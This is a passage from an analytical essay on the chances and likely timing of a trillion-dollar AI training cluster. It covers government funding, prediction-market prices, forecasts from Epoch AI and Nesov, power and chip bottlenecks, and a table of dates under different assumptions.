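The railway and telecom comparisons also leave out how long the assets lasted. Railway lines and buried cables stayed useful for decades, so later owners could profit from them even when the first investors did badly. AI chips wear out or become outdated in about six years. If a trillion-dollar cluster were built too early, two-thirds of the investment would be lost before demand caught up.

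### Could a government pay?

A government could find the money more easily than any company. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated what the United States could build if it spent the same share of GDP on AI as it spent on the Apollo program at its peak, which would be about $244 billion a year. Four years at that rate comes to $976 billion, about the price of the cluster. At the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, about $122 billion a year, the same total would take eight years.

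Berg and Ho calculated that three years of Apollo-scale spending could fund a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP. They got a somewhat larger number by assuming that the government instead pooled the AI chips American companies were expected to buy anyway, about 27 million H100-equivalents needing 7.4 gigawatts. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, a couple of years ahead of the trend. They were not predicting such a project, and the government did not start one in time to meet that date, but their estimates still show what a national program could afford.

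Government money would matter less now than in 2024, since private companies already outspend the Apollo program. But a government could contribute things companies can't buy. Berg and Ho point to the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government put its own orders at the front of the queue. The government used it over 100 times during the Covid pandemic. A priority order could move a cluster ahead of utilities that reserved their turbines and transformers years ago. No single developer has enough chips, but pooling those of several companies could solve that problem. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would bring larger training runs forward by about a year.

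A government could also leave the building to companies and guarantee their debt, as Broadcom and Google have done for Anthropic. Lenders would trust its guarantee even in a slump that hurt every technology company at once, which is the main risk to private guarantees at this scale. But taxpayers would bear the loss if the revenue never came. In return for the guarantee, Congress would probably demand a say in how the cluster was used, so a developer that could raise the money privately would have good reason to do so.

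## What odds do forecasters give, and why do they disagree?

The only explicit odds on a trillion-dollar cluster come from Manifold, where traders put the chance of one before 2031 at 58% in November 2025. That is weak evidence, because only 25 people had traded and they used play money. Most forecasts of total data-center growth, by contrast, leave little room for a single cluster of that size. Much of the disagreement comes from what people count as a cluster and how long they expect spending to keep growing at its recent pace.

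### The prices on Manifold

A Manifold share pays out if the event happens, so its price works as a probability.

| Question | Date | Price | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion cluster before 2029 | July 2025 | 83% | 45 |
| $1 trillion cluster before 2031 | September 2024 | 63% | 20 |
| $1 trillion cluster before 2031 | April 2025 | 65% | 23 |
| $1 trillion cluster before 2031 | November 2025 | 58% | 25 |
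| 100-gigawatt training run before 2031 | April 2025 | 37% | 13 |

Manifold's probability for the trillion-dollar question has barely moved because hardly anyone trades on it. Users had traded 6,332 mana, the site's play currency, by September 2024 and only 7,210 fourteen months later, so nearly nine-tenths of the trading took place within about three months of the essay's publication. The probability mostly reflects what a few readers thought in the summer of 2024. One new trader and 200 mana were enough to lower it from 65% to 58%.

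Manifold's *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced*, which asks about a run costing more than $1 billion, showed 55% when nobody had traded on it. The person who opens a question picks the starting probability.

Thin markets can be badly wrong even when traders use real money. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* describes the weekly Covid questions that the American exchange Kalshi offered in 2021, which averaged about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in late December, and cases did pass that level. By contrast, The Information reported that bets on the release of one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in a week. Someone who knows a lot about data centers has a reason to trade in a market like that, but little reason to correct a play-money price on a question that won't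 resolve until 2031.

The three Manifold prices are also hard to reconcile. At about $40 billion per gigawatt, a 100-gigawatt cluster would cost around $4 trillion, so it should be much less likely than a trillion-dollar one. In April 2025 traders gave the 100-gigawatt cluster a 37% chance and the trillion-dollar cluster 65%, which implies that a trillion-dollar cluster would more likely than not draw 100 gigawatts. That makes sense only if a gigawatt costs roughly $10 billion, as Aschenbrenner estimated.

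In 2022, wind supplied 9.2% of the electricity in the United States, or about 390 terawatt-hours. That is less than half of the 876 that a 100-gigawatt cluster would use in a year. One of the traders who bet on the 100-gigawatt run argued on Manifold that all the country's wind turbines could have powered it in 2022, probably mistaking the turbines' maximum output for their average.

The 83% price of Manifold's *$100B AI training cluster before 2029?* is easier to defend. Fairwater Wisconsin, due in 2028, would cost about $102 billion at Bernstein's price for Rubin systems, or $86 billion at Epoch AI's lower figure. Depreciation would take it below $100 billion, but Microsoft has linked it to its Atlanta site, and the two together could pass the threshold if they train one model. Going from $100 billion to a trillion dollars in two years would take a tenfold increase, but Nesov found that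 spending on the largest system was growing about 2.35-fold a year, or 5.5-fold over two years. Dividing the 58% price of the trillion-dollar market by the 83% price gives about a 70% chance of the second step once the first has happened, which looks too high.

### Questions with lower ceilings

Other forecasting sites have questions about smaller sizes. On Metaculus, users submit forecasts instead of betting, and the site scores them for accuracy. Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) had drawn only 25 forecasters by October 2025, and its scale stops at $1 billion. For the first year to resolve, the median forecast was about $128 million and the answer was $178 million. The median forecast for the last date was already at the top of the scale in October 2024, according to Metaculus. The question covers the cost of the run, not the cluster, and GPT-4's hardware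 cost about 20 times as much as its run. At that ratio, a $1 billion run would need a cluster worth only about $20 billion.

Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, asked its users about announced plans for single sites in *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* (2025). The question uses Epoch AI's data on American sites planned for completion by the end of 2030, and its highest answer is "6,000 MW or more". When the question opened, the largest was Fairwater Wisconsin, at 3,328 megawatts by 2027. Epoch AI has since lowered its estimate for that site to about 2,700 megawatts, with completion in 2028. Unless Epoch AI adds a larger project by December 18, the answer will fall in the lowest range, below 3,000 megawatts.

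Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect AI to use 7% of American electricity in 2030, up from about 1%, according to Aigazine. Seven percent of current generation is an average of 34 gigawatts. The same experts gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, which looks low at the end of 2026, so their electricity forecast may be low too.

The table compares that survey and three forecasts of data-center growth with the two clusters.

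| Forecast | Amount | Share a 25 GW cluster would take | Share a 100 GW cluster would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey: all American AI in 2030 | 34 GW on average | 74% | nearly 3 times the total |
| International Energy Agency: 93 large AI sites | about 50 GW | 50% | twice the total |
| JLL: world growth in data centers of all kinds to 2030 | 97 GW | 26% | slightly more than all of it |
| Columbia Business School: American additions, 2025 to 2032 | 188 GW | 13% | 53% |

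The energy agency's figures come from Morales (2026), *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, which also reports that the agency expects $4 trillion of spending. JLL expects the world's data-center capacity to rise from 103 gigawatts to 200, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026). JLL is a property company that earns money from data-center deals, so it has little reason to forecast low.

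The Columbia model projects a far larger build-out, with nearly $9 trillion invested in American AI capacity by 2032 after allowing for canceled and shrunken projects, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026). That is about $48 billion per gigawatt, close to other recent estimates. One developer could build a 25-gigawatt cluster with less than a quarter of all new capacity only if the build-out were on this scale, and the model's total includes two years beyond 2030.

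### Who expects or plans for the scale

Aschenbrenner has not attached a probability to his projection. He expected government money, as well as AI revenue, to help pay for the cluster. His essay called for a national AI project by 2027 or 2028, with Congress paying trillions of dollars for chips and power. Dubach checked the forecasts in May 2026 and found that the technology and infrastructure forecasts mostly had support, while most of the political ones had failed or the opposite had happened. Congress had not appropriated the trillions. Some of the political deadlines have not passed, but for now private investors would have to pay for the cluster.

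Aschenbrenner also runs an investment fund that stands to gain if markets come to share his expectations. Dubach quotes him as saying, "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x." The fund doesn't explain how well his forecast has done for 2026, but it gives him a strong reason to keep promoting it.

Company leaders have announced larger numbers. In October 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI had committed to more than 30 gigawatts, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion over many years, and hoped eventually to add a gigawatt every week. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2026 that Meta planned to build tens of gigawatts this decade and hundreds over time. When SpaceX bought xAI in February, Elon Musk described a plan for satellites that would add 100 gigawatts of AI computing a year.

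All three were describing fleets or yearly additions, and none promised to train a single model on that much hardware. They also had reasons to sound ambitious. OpenAI depends on outside investors, Zuckerberg has to persuade shareholders to accept enormous spending, and SpaceX sold shares to the public four months after Musk's announcement.

Announced sizes are also much larger than what is being built. Dubach reports that Meta plans to expand Hyperion to 7.5 gigawatts and has ordered ten gas plants for it. Epoch AI, which counts only the parts with a good chance of completion, expects the site to have 1.6 gigawatts of IT power in 2028. A forecaster who uses the announced size will expect a site more than four times as large as one who uses Epoch AI's estimate.

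### Who expects growth to slow first

Researchers at Epoch AI have usually forecast something smaller than Aschenbrenner did. In April 2024, two months before his essay, Fortune (2024) published their projection that the hardware for the most expensive model would cost about $140 billion by 2030. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, called this "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". Fortune added that the uncertainty was huge, partly because outsiders know little about the size and cost of leading models.

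Most of the gap between the two projections comes from the growth rate. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million, which would grow to $136 billion after eight years at 1.9-fold a year. Aschenbrenner's $500 million has to grow 2.6-fold a year to reach a trillion over the same eight years.

Later that year, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* judged that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts were likely possible by 2030. Epoch AI's researchers have since argued that longer construction times will delay the date when one company has a trillion-dollar stock of chips from about 2030 to 2035. They are confident that there will be a delay, but say they may have overstated it, perhaps by a factor of two, because developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and because xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when a project of that size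 typically takes about two years. Half the delay would put the date around 2032 or 2033.

Epoch AI is not disinterested either, since Google DeepMind commissioned its main report on 2030. But a company planning large investments would probably have preferred a forecast of rapid growth, so the commission is not a good reason to distrust the more cautious figures.

Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) gives the most detailed forecast for a single company. He estimates a leading developer's computing capacity at the end of each year and the share it could spare for pre-training its largest model.

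| End of year | One developer's fleet | Available for the largest pre-training run |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 GW | 3 GW |
| 2028 | 17 GW | 5 GW |
| 2029 | 28 GW | 7 GW |
| 2030 | 40 GW | 11 GW |

At $45 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the 2030 fleet would cost about $1.8 trillion, and the part used for pre-training about $500 billion. The fleet figures after 2027 follow SemiAnalysis's estimate of the world's AI computing, so they would be too high if chip production fell short. A year earlier, Nesov had doubted that anyone would build a $770 billion training system by 2030 without a major advance in what AI can do. The new figures are consistent with that view.

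Nesov also expects diminishing returns from larger runs. He assumes that developers have up to 200 trillion tokens of distinct training data, but the run he projects for 2031 would ideally use 3,000 trillion. The developer would have to repeat its data about four times and make the model four times larger than otherwise necessary. He guesses that the improvement from the best models of 2028 to those of 2031 will be about two-thirds as large as the improvement from 2026 to 2028. Epoch AI's estimate of the data available by 2030 is at least twice Nesov's figure, and a developer that believed it would have more reason to attempt a huge run.

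A trader on Manifold made a cruder version of this argument, betting that the gains from extra training compute would be "basically flat" well before a trillion dollars. Whitfill and colleagues measured gains that flattened only somewhat.

### What the disagreement is about

Forecasters can reach opposite answers from the same facts, depending on what they count as the cluster. By Nesov's numbers, a developer will own more than a trillion dollars of chips by the end of 2030 but use about a quarter of them for its largest pre-training run. If reinforcement learning on scattered sites counts under Manifold's rules, a developer would need to commit only about 22 of its 40 gigawatts to qualify. A trader asked whether all of Google's TPUs would qualify if Google trained across them. The question's author replied that the computers must be networked and training one model, so the answer depends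 on how Google uses its TPUs, which it may not publish.

Unclear definitions also affect forecasts of a company's total capacity. FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* (2026) projects about 2.2 gigawatts at the end of 2027, while Nesov expects about 10 and OpenAI plans for more. Since OpenAI already had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, FutureSearch probably counted only a few dedicated sites, such as Abilene, and left out most of the capacity OpenAI rents.

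People who accept a price of $10 billion per gigawatt treat the 2024 table's trillion dollars and 100 gigawatts as one forecast. At current prices they are separate forecasts, and someone can reasonably think that a trillion-dollar cluster is possible but a 100-gigawatt cluster has no realistic chance.

Forecasters also disagree about whether power or chips will run short first. The International Energy Agency names power grids as the main bottleneck, as Morales reports, and the research firm Gartner expects access to power to limit AI by 2030 (Amir, 2026, *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*). Dylan Patel argues that chips have become the tighter limit. A power shortage would leave a developer with a smaller cluster, while a chip shortage would also raise chip prices, so the developer could pass a trillion dollars in spending sooner but get less computing for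 it.

Forecasters disagree most over whether AI's revenue can keep up with spending. Bain, a consulting firm, expects spending on AI infrastructure to reach as much as $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 and says this would take $6 trillion of revenue to justify, according to The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026). TrendForce expects nine companies to spend that much in 2027, on AI and everything else. If both are roughly right, spending will almost stop growing after 2027. Aschenbrenner's projection instead requires AI to begin doing a large share of white-collar work before the decade ends, and Josh You's argument about running out of spare chips implies a similar condition.

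### How much each assumption moves the date

A site with 22 gigawatts of IT power costs about a trillion dollars. New Carlisle had 1.04 gigawatts in October 2026, so the record has to double about 4.4 times to reach that size. The first row follows the trend since 2024, and each of the next five changes one assumption. The last four rows use forecasts for a single developer.

| What reaches $1 trillion | Assumption | Date |
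|---|---|---|
| Largest site | Power keeps doubling every 10 months | June 2030 |
| Largest site | A gigawatt costs $60 billion, the top of Nvidia's range | February 2030 |
| Largest site | It must be worth $1 trillion after depreciation | October 2030 |
| Largest site | It doubles every 12 to 16 months, as The National reports | March 2031 to September 2032 |
| Largest site | A gigawatt costs $10 billion, as in the 2024 table | early 2032 |
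| Largest site | Power doubles every 20 months, as planned sites suggest | early 2034 |
| One developer's fleet | Nesov's forecast | mid-2029 |
| One developer's fleet | Epoch AI's trend, without longer lead times | about 2030 |
| One developer's fleet | Epoch AI's trend, with longer lead times | about 2035 |
| Largest pre-training run | Nesov's forecast, extended at the same pace | late 2032 |

Choosing among the prices people now quote moves the date by only a few months, and depreciation matters about as little. Changing the growth rate or switching from a fleet to a training run moves it by years. Manifold's deadline, the end of 2030, is only two months after the date in the depreciation row, so even if the ten-month trend held for four more years, a single delayed building could decide the bet.
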